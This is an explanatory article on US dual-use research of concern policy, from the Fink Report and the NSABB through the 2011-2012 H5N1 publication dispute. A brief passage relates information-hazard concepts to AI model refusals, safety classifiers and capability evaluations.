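# Dual-use research of concern policy as a precedent for restricting hazardous AI outputs

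## What is dual-use research of concern, and why did it become a policy question?

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a term from United States biosecurity policy for the narrow class of life-sciences research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to cause serious and broad harm. Since 2001 the US government, its scientific advisers and journal editors have argued over which biological research is too dangerous to fund or publish. Companies that build AI models now make similar decisions about which questions about pathogens their models should refuse and which test details to leave out of safety reports.

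The wider term, dual-use research, covers any research with a legitimate purpose whose results could also serve a harmful one. The phrase comes from arms control, where it describes civilian technology with military uses. In biology the two uses are hard to separate. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink Report after the committee's chair, Gerald Fink, points out that many of the methods behind live vaccines also have offensive applications. A policy that restricted all dual-use research would restrict a large part of modern biology, so officials needed a narrower category.

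### The official definition

The last official definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) is in the U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024). The current policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), replaced the 2024 policy and does not define DURC. It instead regulates "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that changes a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous. Under the 2024 definition, life-sciences research is DURC if it meets three conditions.

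Research falls into the category only if a hazardous result is "reasonably anticipated", meaning that scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with a more than trivial likelihood. They need not be confident, but a result they consider technically possible though highly unlikely does not count. The definition also ties this judgement to "current understanding", so the same experiment might fall outside the category one year and inside it a few years later, when the field knows more.

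The result must also be usable for harm "with no, or only minor, modification". If a hostile group would need years of further research to turn a finding into a weapon, the finding is dual-use but not of concern. An earlier draft, *Draft Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research of Concern* (2006), made the same point by referring to results that someone could "directly" misapply. It came from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the government chartered in 2004 to advise it on these questions.

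Finally, the misuse must pose a "significant threat", with possible consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment, military equipment or national security. This condition concerns scale, so a result that might help a poisoner kill one person would presumably not meet it.

These phrases have no numerical thresholds, so reviewers must decide what likelihood counts as "non-trivial" and how much modification counts as "minor," and two competent reviewers can disagree.

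Most biology is dual-use without being of concern. For example, researchers learned to put the human gene for insulin into microbes, which then produce the hormone for people with diabetes. This research is dual-use in the sense that someone could also use the general skill of moving a gene from one organism to another to give a microbe a harmful trait. But no expert would expect work on insulin production to yield a weapon. The hormone itself threatens no population, and an attacker who started from this research would still have nearly all of the work to do, with a different organism and a different gene.

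The 2024 rules required oversight for an even narrower set of projects. A project had to involve an agent or toxin within a defined scope, and it had to produce, or experts had to expect it to produce, one of nine listed outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or one that standard tests no longer detect. The research institution or funding agency also had to conclude that the project was DURC. The U.S. government's guidance stated that research outside its lists could also meet the definition, and it encouraged scientists to watch for such research.

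The category deals with misuse, not accidents. Biosafety is the prevention of accidental exposure or release, while biosecurity is the prevention of theft and deliberate misuse. The NSABB's *Draft Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research*, a set of slides from March 2006, treated the concern as a matter of biosecurity, focusing on what others might do with the results rather than how the scientists carried out the research. Policies on enhanced pathogens have since combined the two, because an altered virus could escape from a laboratory or inspire deliberate misuse.

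### The anthrax letters and the turn to knowledge

American officials were already worried about biological weapons in the 1990s. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run a major secret programme despite joining the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. American officials suspected that other states had programmes too.

In the autumn of 2001, shortly after the attacks of September 11, someone sent anthrax through the US mail. In the following years, the government said the sender was most likely a microbiologist based in the United States. Ronald Atlas, a microbiologist, wrote in *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2006 essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, that this led the public to see scientists as people who could do great harm as well as great good.

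After the alarm, the biodefence research budget at the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, rose from $25 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2002. Atlas defends the spending by arguing that the same research helps against natural epidemics, which seems right. The money also paid for new high-security laboratories, and so for more of the kind of research that had begun to worry people.

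Congress tightened control over the pathogens themselves, but there were good reasons to doubt this would be enough. Except for smallpox virus, all the microbes that could serve as weapons occur in nature. The means to work with them had also spread around the world, and the National Research Council committee called it futile to think anyone could lock up dangerous pathogens as governments lock up nuclear material. Published knowledge had already helped weapons programmes. According to Atlas, those of Iraq and South Africa relied heavily on the open literature and sent bright graduate students to Western universities.

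Biologists had little practice with this kind of problem. Many physicists had worked on government weapons research since the Second World War, whereas the United States had confined its biological programme to defence since 1969. The life scientists' best-known precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where they discussed the safety of gene splicing. They feared that an altered organism might do harm. The guidelines that followed aimed to keep such organisms inside the laboratory while letting knowledge circulate freely, but after 2001 people feared the knowledge itself.

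### Three contested experiments

The Fink committee, which would recommend that scientists largely govern themselves, discussed three published experiments that had caused alarm.

The most famous case came from Australia, where mice are a serious pest. Researchers altered mousepox virus so that it would spread among wild mice and make them infertile. One change, which they hoped would make the infertility permanent, unexpectedly made the virus far more lethal, and it killed even mice that vaccination should have protected. Mousepox does not endanger people, but it is related to smallpox. Critics feared that the paper showed how to make a smallpox virus that could defeat the human vaccine, and some said the journal should have cut the methods section or rejected the paper.

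The researchers had asked colleagues whether they should submit the article. The reviewers and editors at the *Journal of Virology* raised no concern about misuse, and the article appeared in February 2001. After the outcry, the editor-in-chief reviewed the decision and stood by it. The National Research Council committee also supported publication. It argued that the techniques were already in the literature, that earlier work made the result predictable, and that publication warned other scientists that vaccination could fail in this way and let them start on countermeasures. It added that the researchers could just as well have published in an Australian or European journal, beyond the reach of any American rule.

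In the second experiment, conducted in the United States, Eckard Wimmer and colleagues assembled poliovirus from chemically synthesised pieces of genetic material, without a natural sample, and reported in *Science* that the product was infectious. News coverage suggested that anyone could now make any virus from ingredients on open sale. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, introduced a House resolution that criticised the publication and called on editors to exercise restraint, but it did not pass. Many scientists doubted that the work posed a serious threat. Researchers had established the underlying principle by 1981, the method was a slow and laborious way to obtain a virus, and the synthetic version was weaker than the natural one.

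In the smallpox case, Ariella Rosengard and colleagues wanted to know why smallpox killed 30 to 40 percent of the people it infected, while vaccinia, the related virus in the vaccine, causes no disease in people with healthy immune systems. They compared a protein that both viruses use against the immune system and found the smallpox version much more effective against human defences. The worry was that their paper showed a possible way to make vaccinia dangerous. According to a commentary on the paper, such a virus was very unlikely to come close to smallpox. The committee acknowledged that some readers might find this case more troubling than the other two, but it also saw a benefit, because scientists could now look for drugs or vaccines that disabled the protein.

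The committee defended the mousepox and smallpox papers on two grounds that are in slight tension: attackers could learn little that was new or useful from the work, and defenders could learn something important. These can both be true, since a warning may help defenders even if a determined attacker could have worked out the same possibility anyway. But attackers can read a warning published in a journal too, so the argument depends on defenders making better use of it than attackers do. The committee gave plausible reasons for thinking they would, but no evidence that they had.

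### Four points of control

Critics objected to these papers after the research was finished. A government or scientific community that wants to prevent misuse can act earlier, and it can intervene at four points: funding, the conduct of research, publication and access to materials.

Funding controls apply before the work starts. An agency can refuse to fund a project or attach conditions to the money. The U.S. government's 2026 policy relies mainly on these controls. It prohibits federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body before an agency may fund them. The weakness of this approach, acknowledged in a footnote to the policy, is that stopping such research everywhere in the United States, including privately funded research, would take further legislation.

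Conduct covers what happens in the laboratory once a project is under way, including safety rules, staff training, review by a local committee and the power to stop the work. That power matters because research can produce a hazard that nobody foresaw, as the mousepox researchers discovered. Under the 2026 policy, a federally funded scientist whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must halt it at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The rule depends on scientists recognising when their work has reached that point and reporting it against their own interest, although they can lose up to five years of federal life-sciences funding if they don't.

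Decisions about publishing dual-use research have mostly rested with journal editors. In 2003 a group of editors and publishers declared that when the potential harm of a paper outweighs its benefits, "the paper should be modified, or not be published." Several journals then set up formal reviews, which some scientists regarded as responsible and others as self-censorship. The federal government has been cautious about intervening, partly because a Cold War directive favours openness in university research. Even the 2026 policy, which is strict about funding, says only that editors "could consider" a more stringent review for papers of this kind. Control at this stage also comes late, because retracting an article doesn't erase what readers have already learned from it.

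Access to materials is the most traditional of the four. In 1995 a member of a white supremacist group tried to obtain plague bacteria from a US culture collection, when no federal law controlled possession of dangerous pathogens. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 barred certain people from possessing "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on an official list, and made it a crime for anyone to hold a biological agent without a peaceful justification. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 added clearance by law enforcement, and Atlas reports that a few researchers destroyed their cultures rather than submit to FBI screening. Because these are laws rather than grant conditions, they bind people who have never applied for federal money. The 2026 policy leaves the select-agent rules in force. But culture collections only partly control access to microbes that someone can collect from the wild or assemble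 from synthetic pieces.

### Information hazards, and some terms from AI

Three of these controls can apply to organisms and equipment as well as to knowledge. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced a separate term for danger that comes from knowledge alone. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition is limited to true information because false information does damage in other ways. The concept is also much broader than biology and covers, for example, a burglar learning when a family will be away.

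Bostrom distinguishes several forms of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could act on without the details, and sometimes just demonstrating that something can be done is enough. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out a potent possibility among facts that are already public. An attacker must search among countless options, and public discussion can shorten the search. This weakens one popular defence of the mousepox and poliovirus papers, that the science was already in the literature. The information may have been available for years without anyone who wished to misuse it noticing how it could be used.

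But secrecy has risks too. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. His paper catalogues possible harms without estimating how common or serious they are, so it cannot settle whether any particular result should stay private.

The two vocabularies have since converged. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, coins the phrase "information hazard of concern" for information that meets the DURC tests of minor modification and significant threat. The U.S. government's 2026 policy lists an information hazard among the negative effects that reviewers may consider.

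An AI model can also pass on hazardous information. Developers try to prevent this with refusals, in which the model is trained to decline a request or a separate filter blocks the exchange. This filter, called a safety classifier, is a second model that reads requests and answers and stops those it rates as hazardous. These safeguards should block a request for help making a virus spread faster but allow a student's question about how vaccines work. Developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model without safeguards could give meaningful help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. They describe the tests and safeguards in a system card, a report published with a new model that some developers call a model card or model report.

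## What did the Fink Report propose, and what was the NSABB set up to do?

The laws of 2001 and 2002 controlled who could hold dangerous microbes, but they did not require anyone to assess, before an experiment began, whether its results might help make a weapon. Gerald Fink's committee met between April 2002 and January 2003 to consider that gap, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007).

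The committee had to review the existing US rules on research with pathogens, judge whether they could prevent the destructive use of biotechnology, and recommend changes that would let legitimate work continue. It confined itself to advanced research that might cause catastrophic harm and set aside cruder attacks, such as spreading a common food-poisoning germ. The existing rules protected laboratory workers and the surrounding environment reasonably well, but no national or international body had the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits.

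### The seven recommendations

The National Research Council committee proposed a series of filters, starting with scientists. Most biologists had given little thought to weapons since the treaty of the early 1970s, so the committee first recommended that professional societies teach their members about misuse. It also argued that biologists have a moral duty to avoid contributing to biological warfare or terrorism. That duty requires scientists to take reasonable steps, but not to guarantee that nobody will ever misuse a finding, which would be impossible.

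The second recommendation was to review certain experiments before they start, and the third was to leave the screening of publications to scientists and journals. The fourth was to create a national advisory board to guide both kinds of review.

The committee's fifth recommendation was to rely on the laws Congress had just passed to govern materials and staff. The committee saw little to gain from tracking people with relevant skills, because basic training in microbiology is available all over the world. Its sixth recommendation asked the security and law enforcement agencies to open lasting channels of communication with biologists. The seventh called for an International Forum on Biosecurity to harmonise rules between countries. The committee warned that American oversight would "ultimately afford little protection" if other countries did not adopt something similar.

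### The experiments of concern

The second recommendation needed a way to pick out the experiments that deserved review. The committee named seven classes, which it called "experiments of concern". An experiment belongs on the list if it would:

- show how to make a human or animal vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to drugs that are useful against it in people, animals or crops;
- make a pathogen cause worse disease, or make a harmless microbe cause disease;
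- help a pathogen spread more easily, within a species or between species;
- change which species a pathogen can infect, for example by letting an animal disease infect people;
- help a pathogen escape diagnostic tests or other means of detection;
- turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon, for example by making it hardier in the open environment.

The committee wanted informed scientists to discuss these experiments before anyone carried them out or, failing that, before anyone published them in full. It did not want to ban them. The list describes results rather than organisms, unlike the official list of select agents, so it can cover work on a microbe that nobody yet considers dangerous. Later US rules reused much of the list.

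The committee deliberately kept the list short. It covered only microbes and their products, and only experiments that were already feasible or soon would be. The committee expected the list would have to grow.

The committee proposed running the reviews through a system that biologists already knew. Institutions that took money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources, had to have an institutional biosafety committee. About 400 of these local committees had registered with the NIH. Researchers would state on the form they already submitted whether their project fell into one of the seven classes. The local committee would then weigh the benefits against the dangers and either clear the project or refer it upwards.

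Referred projects would go to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a national panel at the NIH. According to the National Research Council report, the panel could let a project proceed, ask for changes to reduce the risk, or recommend against it, and the NIH director might make the final decision. The Fink committee wanted this review to cover universities, government laboratories and companies, whoever funded the work.

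Early review can catch a danger before the results spread. By the time a scientist submits a manuscript, colleagues may have heard the results at meetings or in conversation. But early review depends on someone foreseeing the result. The mousepox researchers did not expect theirs, so they might well have left the box on the form empty, and a volunteer reading that form might not have spotted the danger either.

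### Why leave it to scientists?

This design is only partly "self-governance," because an NIH director who could refuse permission for an experiment would be exercising government power. For publication, though, the committee wanted no formal government regulation, and it gave several reasons.

The committee mainly doubted that a regulation could sort acceptable from unacceptable research in advance. Whether a paper helps defenders more than attackers depends on technical details that differ from case to case, and even an expert in one field may misjudge work in another.

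The committee also opposed a "sensitive but unclassified" category of information, which some officials and commentators were discussing. A 1985 directive on openness makes classification the government's tool for controlling the results of federally funded basic research, and the new category would have fallen between classified and open information. The committee feared that scientists who could not tell what the category covered might avoid biodefence research altogether. It judged this danger to be significantly greater, at the time, than the danger of someone inadvertently publishing a hazardous result. It measured neither danger, so this is expert opinion.

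The committee also cited Asilomar as a precedent, crediting the guidelines that followed the 1975 conference with preventing any untoward event while allowing rapid progress. This is the weakest of the arguments, because those guidelines contained organisms, not knowledge. A scientist who handles an altered microbe carelessly may be the first to fall ill, but one who publishes a hazardous method probably won't be harmed by it and may never learn that anyone misused it.

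The local committees attracted the sharpest criticism. In October 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, published a report titled *Mandate for Failure*. Shea writes that critics considered the system highly flawed and often far from rigorous. Volunteers typically staffed the committees, whose quality varied between institutions. It was also unclear what would happen if a committee objected to a project on security grounds and the researcher disagreed. Many scientists, by contrast, already found the select-agent rules burdensome and did not want a similar regime for ideas. The Fink committee acknowledged that its system would need substantial new money at every stage but did not estimate how much.

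### The editors' statement of February 2003

On 15 February 2003, before the report came out, a group of editors, publishers and scientists released a *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*, which appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The author list printed in *Science* includes Fink, along with Eckard Wimmer and Ariella Rosengard, whose papers on poliovirus and smallpox had helped to start the argument.

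The signatories, who called themselves the Journal Editors and Authors Group, pledged to modify or reject overly hazardous papers. Some of their journals already had a process for reviewing such papers, and the others promised to introduce one in good time and to tell readers and authors when they did. The group noted that scientists also share results through seminars, meetings and websites, and said that journals and societies could encourage them to take care there too.

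In the statement, the editors also pledged to publish papers in enough detail for other scientists to reproduce them, Michael Hagmann reported in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*. An editor who cuts the methods from a hazardous paper breaks that pledge. The Fink committee described the same dilemma, and neither group resolved it. The committee said that removing methods violates the norm that other scientists can challenge every result, while printing them may help a weapons programme.

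The editors set no threshold for harm and no common procedure. Stanley Falkow (2003), a microbiologist, objected to this in a PNAS response titled *"Statement on scientific publication and security" fails to provide necessary guidelines*. *Anthrax? Censor It, Quick* (2003), an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, accused the journals of protecting themselves from government regulation at the expense of openness, and argued that they would withhold information that could help prevent attacks. Hagmann also reported that some people saw the statement as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed rules.

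The promise may have been self-interested, as suspected, but it could still be useful. Falkow's complaint seems more serious, because two editors could follow the statement faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same paper, and an author could not predict either decision. The Fink committee still called the statement an important step and hoped that a national board would help editors develop their procedures.

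### The board the government created

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chartered that board on 4 March 2004. The committee had called it the National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense, and the department changed the last word to Biosecurity. The NSABB first met about sixteen months later, on 30 June and 1 July 2005.

The charter allowed up to 25 voting members from outside the federal government, whom the HHS secretary appointed after consulting other departments. According to the transcript of the NSABB's *Inaugural Meeting* (2005), the board was mostly physicians and biologists, but it also included a retired general and a retired admiral. Eighteen nonvoting members represented federal agencies, including the intelligence community. The NIH ran the board's office.

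Elias Zerhouni, then the NIH director, told the new members that no set of guidelines would succeed without a "culture of responsibility" among scientists worldwide. He wanted researchers to ask themselves whether someone could misuse their work and what they should do to prevent it. Paul Keim, one of the members, described the situation as a race against bioterrorists in which the United States had to avoid slowing itself down more than it slowed its opponents.

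The NSABB was an advisory board with no power to stop an experiment or a paper. Its charter listed twelve duties, including developing criteria for identifying dual-use research, drafting guidelines for overseeing it, recommending a code of conduct and advising on publication policy.

The Fink committee wanted local committees to refer difficult projects to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and perhaps to the NIH director, who could refuse permission. Under its charter, the NSABB was instead to advise on how local committees should refer cases to the NSABB itself, which could offer only guidance. The charter also focused on research that the federal government conducted or supported, while the Fink committee had wanted to include private companies.

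The committee had also wanted the board to review the select-agent list and to advise on new vaccines and drugs, so that its members would keep the benefits of research in mind. Neither task is among the charter's twelve duties, although the secretary could add others. The charter went further than the committee on training. The Fink Report had called on professional societies to educate scientists, whereas the charter gave the board the task of making recommendations on mandatory programmes at federally funded institutions.

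The largest difference was timing. The committee had designed the board to support a review system, but the government created the board first. In April 2007, three years after the board was chartered, Shea could still describe the review system only as a draft.

### Two papers in 2005

Two disputes in the board's first year showed who actually decided what the public could read.

In the first case, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu wrote a paper for PNAS modelling what might happen if terrorists contaminated the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. HHS objected to publication, and the journal delayed the paper but then published it. A news report of the journal's decision appeared on 29 June 2005, the day before the NSABB first met, so the board played no part in it. Wein and Liu did not work for the government and had not used government money for the research, so HHS had little means of stopping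 publication beyond persuasion.

The milk paper also does not fit any of the seven experiments of concern very well. It analysed a weakness in a food system without altering a microbe or making a toxin more potent, and HHS considered the analysis itself dangerous. A local biosafety committee that reviewed laboratory work would have had no obvious reason to see the paper.

The second dispute concerned the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Terrence Tumpey and colleagues had reconstructed a virus with all the identified gene sequences of the original, and *Science* planned to publish their account in October 2005. Some people thought the public health benefits justified the work, while others considered both the experiment and its publication reckless.

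Shortly before publication, the HHS secretary asked the NSABB for advice. The board voted unanimously in favor of publication because it judged that the scientific benefits outweighed the risk of misuse. It also recommended an editorial on the security implications, which *Science* printed with the paper.

Some observers counted this as a success for the new board, but Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, disagreed. He complained of an "11th-hour intervention" by the secretary's office, because the heads of two federal health agencies had already reviewed the paper and supported publication. He thought the NSABB should develop general principles rather than review individual papers. He said he would have published the paper even if the board had objected, unless the government had classified it.

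Kennedy was at least partly wrong about the board's role. Under its charter, the NSABB was to give guidance on specific experiments that were especially complex examples of dual-use research or represented a new kind of it. The charter did not make clear whether this duty extended to finished manuscripts. Kennedy's remark about classification was more important because it accurately stated the limits of the board's influence. A unanimous recommendation to publish could not test those limits because the editor already wanted to publish.

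*Nature*, a British journal, published the last three of the virus's gene sequences at the same time. Even if the NSABB had advised against the *Science* paper and Kennedy had agreed to drop it, *Nature* could still have printed its own. The government's timing was also odd, because several of the authors were federal employees and it could have raised its concerns long before the paper reached an editor.

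### The 2007 framework

Meanwhile, the board's working groups were trying to supply the general principles that Kennedy wanted. In July 2006 the NSABB approved draft criteria for identifying dual-use research, tools for communicating it responsibly, and recommendations for codes of conduct. In June 2007 it published a proposed oversight framework that combined them.

The NSABB's framework introduced dual-use research of concern as the test for closer review. The Fink Report had listed experiments, and the NSABB added a general criterion that reviewers could apply to experiments nobody had thought to list. This criterion was close to the later official definition.

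How broadly to define dual-use research of concern was partly a practical matter, as Shea explains. A broad definition would give local reviewers so many proposals that they might start approving them without proper scrutiny, while a narrow one would save them time but could miss an experiment that people later regretted. The NSABB tried to avoid both problems by using a fairly broad definition and spreading the work among many people. The researcher would make the first assessment, and if the project appeared to be of concern, the institution would consider how serious the risk was and how to manage it.

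The framework offered a set of questions that authors, institutions and editors could work through before publication. They would first consider what information was new, whether someone could use it directly to cause harm or whether it revealed a weakness in public health defences, and how soon a threat might arise. They would then weigh these risks against what the findings could contribute to science or public health. An author might publish the work unchanged, add an explanation of its benefits, remove certain details, wait until a safeguard was in place, or share the work with a smaller audience.

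These questions partly met Falkow's objection, since editors now had a common procedure to follow. But the framework did not specify how much benefit would justify a given risk, and perhaps no general document could.

Its critics focused on the first step. Researchers and their institutions have a stake in a project's success, so they may be slow to notice how someone could misuse it. Arms control advocates added that even federally funded institutions had followed existing guidelines unevenly. The penalty for violating the recombinant DNA guidelines was the possible loss of federal funding, so companies that took none had little to fear.

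## Why did the NSABB ask for two H5N1 papers to be cut, then change its mind?

*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern* reports that the framework the NSABB proposed in 2007 was still awaiting an official government response when the board received two unpublished influenza papers in the autumn of 2011.

Both papers concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that has worried public health officials since 1997. It rarely infects people and seldom spreads between them. But *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air among mammals.

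Two teams each made a flu virus that ferrets could pass to one another through the air. Flu researchers often use ferrets because their infections resemble human ones in some respects. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam worked with H5N1 itself and submitted its paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo put one H5N1 gene into a milder flu virus and submitted its paper to *Nature*.

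Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called the experiment "stupid" and its result "very bad news", and said the virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. Alarming headlines followed, and he later spent months explaining that the virus was less deadly than people had thought.

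### Research the government had asked for

In 2006 the NIH convened a panel to set priorities for bird flu research. The panel called for experiments on how the virus might evolve to spread between people, and the NIH then funded several, including Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that members paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". His account appears in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published in *Nature* in May 2012.

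Paul Keim, by then the NSABB's acting chair, thought they should have. The projects fell into at least two of the Fink Report's seven classes because they changed which species a pathogen could infect and helped it spread.

A timeline that Mellon (2012) showed at a meeting on research policy lists a University of Wisconsin review for both biosafety and dual use at the grant stage, so misuse did get some consideration beforehand. But the security implications came before the NSABB only after both teams had finished their experiments and written them up. By then the viruses existed, Fouchier had announced his main result to a hall full of colleagues, and publication was the only one of the four points of intervention left.

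### The first review

On 12 October 2011, eight board members began to receive the two manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen nonvoting members and advisers. They spent five and a half weeks on the papers, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls.

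Accounts differ on when the board decided. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* places the vote at a meeting in December 2011, but the people who ran the process date it to November. Keim (2012) did so in his Senate testimony, *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, and Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, did so in her slides, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012). Scientific American gives the day as 21 November. The H5N1 researchers received the recommendations on 1 December, and the NIH announced them on 20 December, which probably explains the later date.

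The board agreed unanimously that neither paper should appear in full, but Keim testified that it split over the decision to allow redacted versions. Its recommendations, which Zimmer printed in full in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, were to publish the conclusions but leave out the experimental details and mutation data that would let someone repeat the work. The board also wanted the authors to add text on the purpose of the research, its possible public health benefits and the safety measures they had taken.

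HHS agreed and passed the advice, which was not binding, to the authors and editors.

Bruce Alberts, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, said his response to the request would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for giving the missing information to every responsible scientist who asked. Philip Campbell, his counterpart at *Nature*, also wanted researchers to have access to the full methods and data. Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). The article was published by CIDRAP News, a news service run by the research centre that the board member Michael Osterholm directed.

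Keim told the same news service that this was a request to postpone publication, not censorship. He expected the details to get out eventually, as those of nuclear weapons had, and hoped the delay would give vaccine and drug developers a head start. Delay is a more modest aim than permanent secrecy and easier to defend. But it doesn't quite match the written recommendations, which set no date for releasing the withheld details.

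### The argument for cutting the papers

The board members explained their reasoning in *Science* on 31 January 2012 (reprinted with the other official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013). They wrote that H5N1 had killed 59 percent of the people known to have caught it and that people have no immunity to it. They warned that if the virus became able to spread between people and stayed as deadly, it might cause an epidemic that killed more people than the one in 1918. The board said the potential harm was of "unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefits of full publication.

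The fatality figure was disputed. Peter Palese, a flu researcher, argued that it was too high because it counted people sick enough to reach a hospital and missed those who caught the virus without symptoms. Osterholm and a co-author replied that blood surveys supported a rate of between 30 and 80 percent. The argument about severity would hold even if the figure were far too high. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, told a Senate hearing that seasonal flu infects 10 to 20 percent of the world's population each year (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). He said an H5N1 strain that spread as widely and kept its recorded fatality rate would threaten hundreds of millions of lives, and a strain 100 times less lethal would still threaten millions.

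This arithmetic leaves out probability. The board acknowledged that judging the risk meant judging the intentions and abilities of people who might wish to do harm, but it estimated neither. No one knew whether a virus that spread among ferrets would also spread among people.

The second consideration was that publication is irreversible. "You can't unring a bell," Osterholm said more than once. If the board withheld the details and later found that it had been too cautious, it could still release them, but it couldn't take them back once they were published. This is a good reason to wait if waiting does little harm, which the board's critics did not believe.

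Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, had been very uncomfortable with redaction, which he saw as a slippery slope. He came to support it because the data and expert analysis convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat, and he didn't want to "put a recipe out there". Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the board also feared a full account would lead more laboratories to work on such viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

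The less skill an experiment takes, the more people a published method can help, but the more easily a competent reader can reconstruct a method that has been removed. The board wanted the main conclusion published because the world needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. In Bostrom's terms, it would have released an idea hazard while withholding the data hazard. Such a redaction protects best against people who can follow instructions but cannot devise them, and the board did not say how many dangerous people fit that description.

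### The case for publishing

Supporters of publication mostly argued that it could help surveillance. Scientists already collected flu viruses from birds, and knowing which genetic changes to look for might help them notice a dangerous strain before it reached people. Health officials could also use the information to decide which strains to make vaccines against and how much vaccine to stockpile. Alberts added that the virus was sensitive to antiviral drugs and to some candidate vaccines, so knowledge of it might speed the development of treatments.

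Inglesby doubted most of this. He told the Senate that surveillance systems did not routinely collect genetic data from birds and analysed very few sequences as they came in. If they had found one of the mutations in a flock, the response would still have been to kill the infected birds, as in any H5N1 outbreak. He also did not think anyone needed the research to make an H5N1 vaccine. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, conceded that there was little capacity to use the mutation data at once, but replied that an agency that paid only for immediate benefits would not do much research, because knowledge builds up in small steps. That seems a fair defence of funding the research, but a weaker one of publishing the details straight away, which was the decision the board faced.

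Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, told Zimmer that scientific papers exist so that others can duplicate their findings. Restricting the details, he said, would shut out the little-known scientists who often do the best experiments because they bring a fresh view. He also denied that the paper was dangerous. He argued that nobody could conclude that mutations selected in ferrets would affect how the virus spread among people, so the findings enabled only more experiments.

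His second point is hard to reconcile with the case for surveillance. If the ferret results don't predict what would happen in people, health officials gain little by searching birds for the same mutations. Anyone who defends publication on both grounds has to argue that the results are informative enough to guide a warning system but too uncertain to help an attacker.

The opposite view is easier to defend: the mutation data could be quite useful for harm but only moderately useful for warning. An attacker can use any set of mutations that makes the virus dangerous, while a surveillance officer needs to know which ones will arise in nature, and those may be different. Six members of the board later took a similar position. They said that too much attention to the laboratory mutations might even distract officials from more important ones in the wild.

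### The researchers' pause and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012 leading flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that might make highly dangerous bird flu viruses spread more easily among mammals, and on work with the H5N1 viruses that already spread among ferrets. Other H5N1 research continued. The NIH and other US agencies said they would observe the pause too. A later report by the board gives the number of signatories as 36, Lab Manager's *Scientists Voluntarily Pause Controversial Research* gives 39, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern* gives 40.

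The board compared the moment with Asilomar, where scientists had held off on experiments while they worked out rules. It had discussed a pause in communicating such results, but the researchers paused the experiments, saying that governments and organisations needed time to find solutions. Fauci told the Senate that he had encouraged the researchers to pause. Press reports at the time also said that they feared heavy-handed regulation.

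Keim later said that the investigators disliked redaction, as did the people who would not receive the data, and that the government disliked it because officials couldn't work out how to do it. Redaction also caused diplomatic difficulty. In 2011, after years of negotiation, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed a framework under which countries share samples of flu viruses and receive a share of the benefits. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw an American redaction as a decision to withhold information from them. On 30 December the WHO warned that the research must not undermine the agreement.

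The WHO brought 22 people, most of them flu researchers, to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The group included Fouchier, Kawaoka and Keim, as well as representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted manuscripts under tight security, and Fouchier and Kawaoka explained their work.

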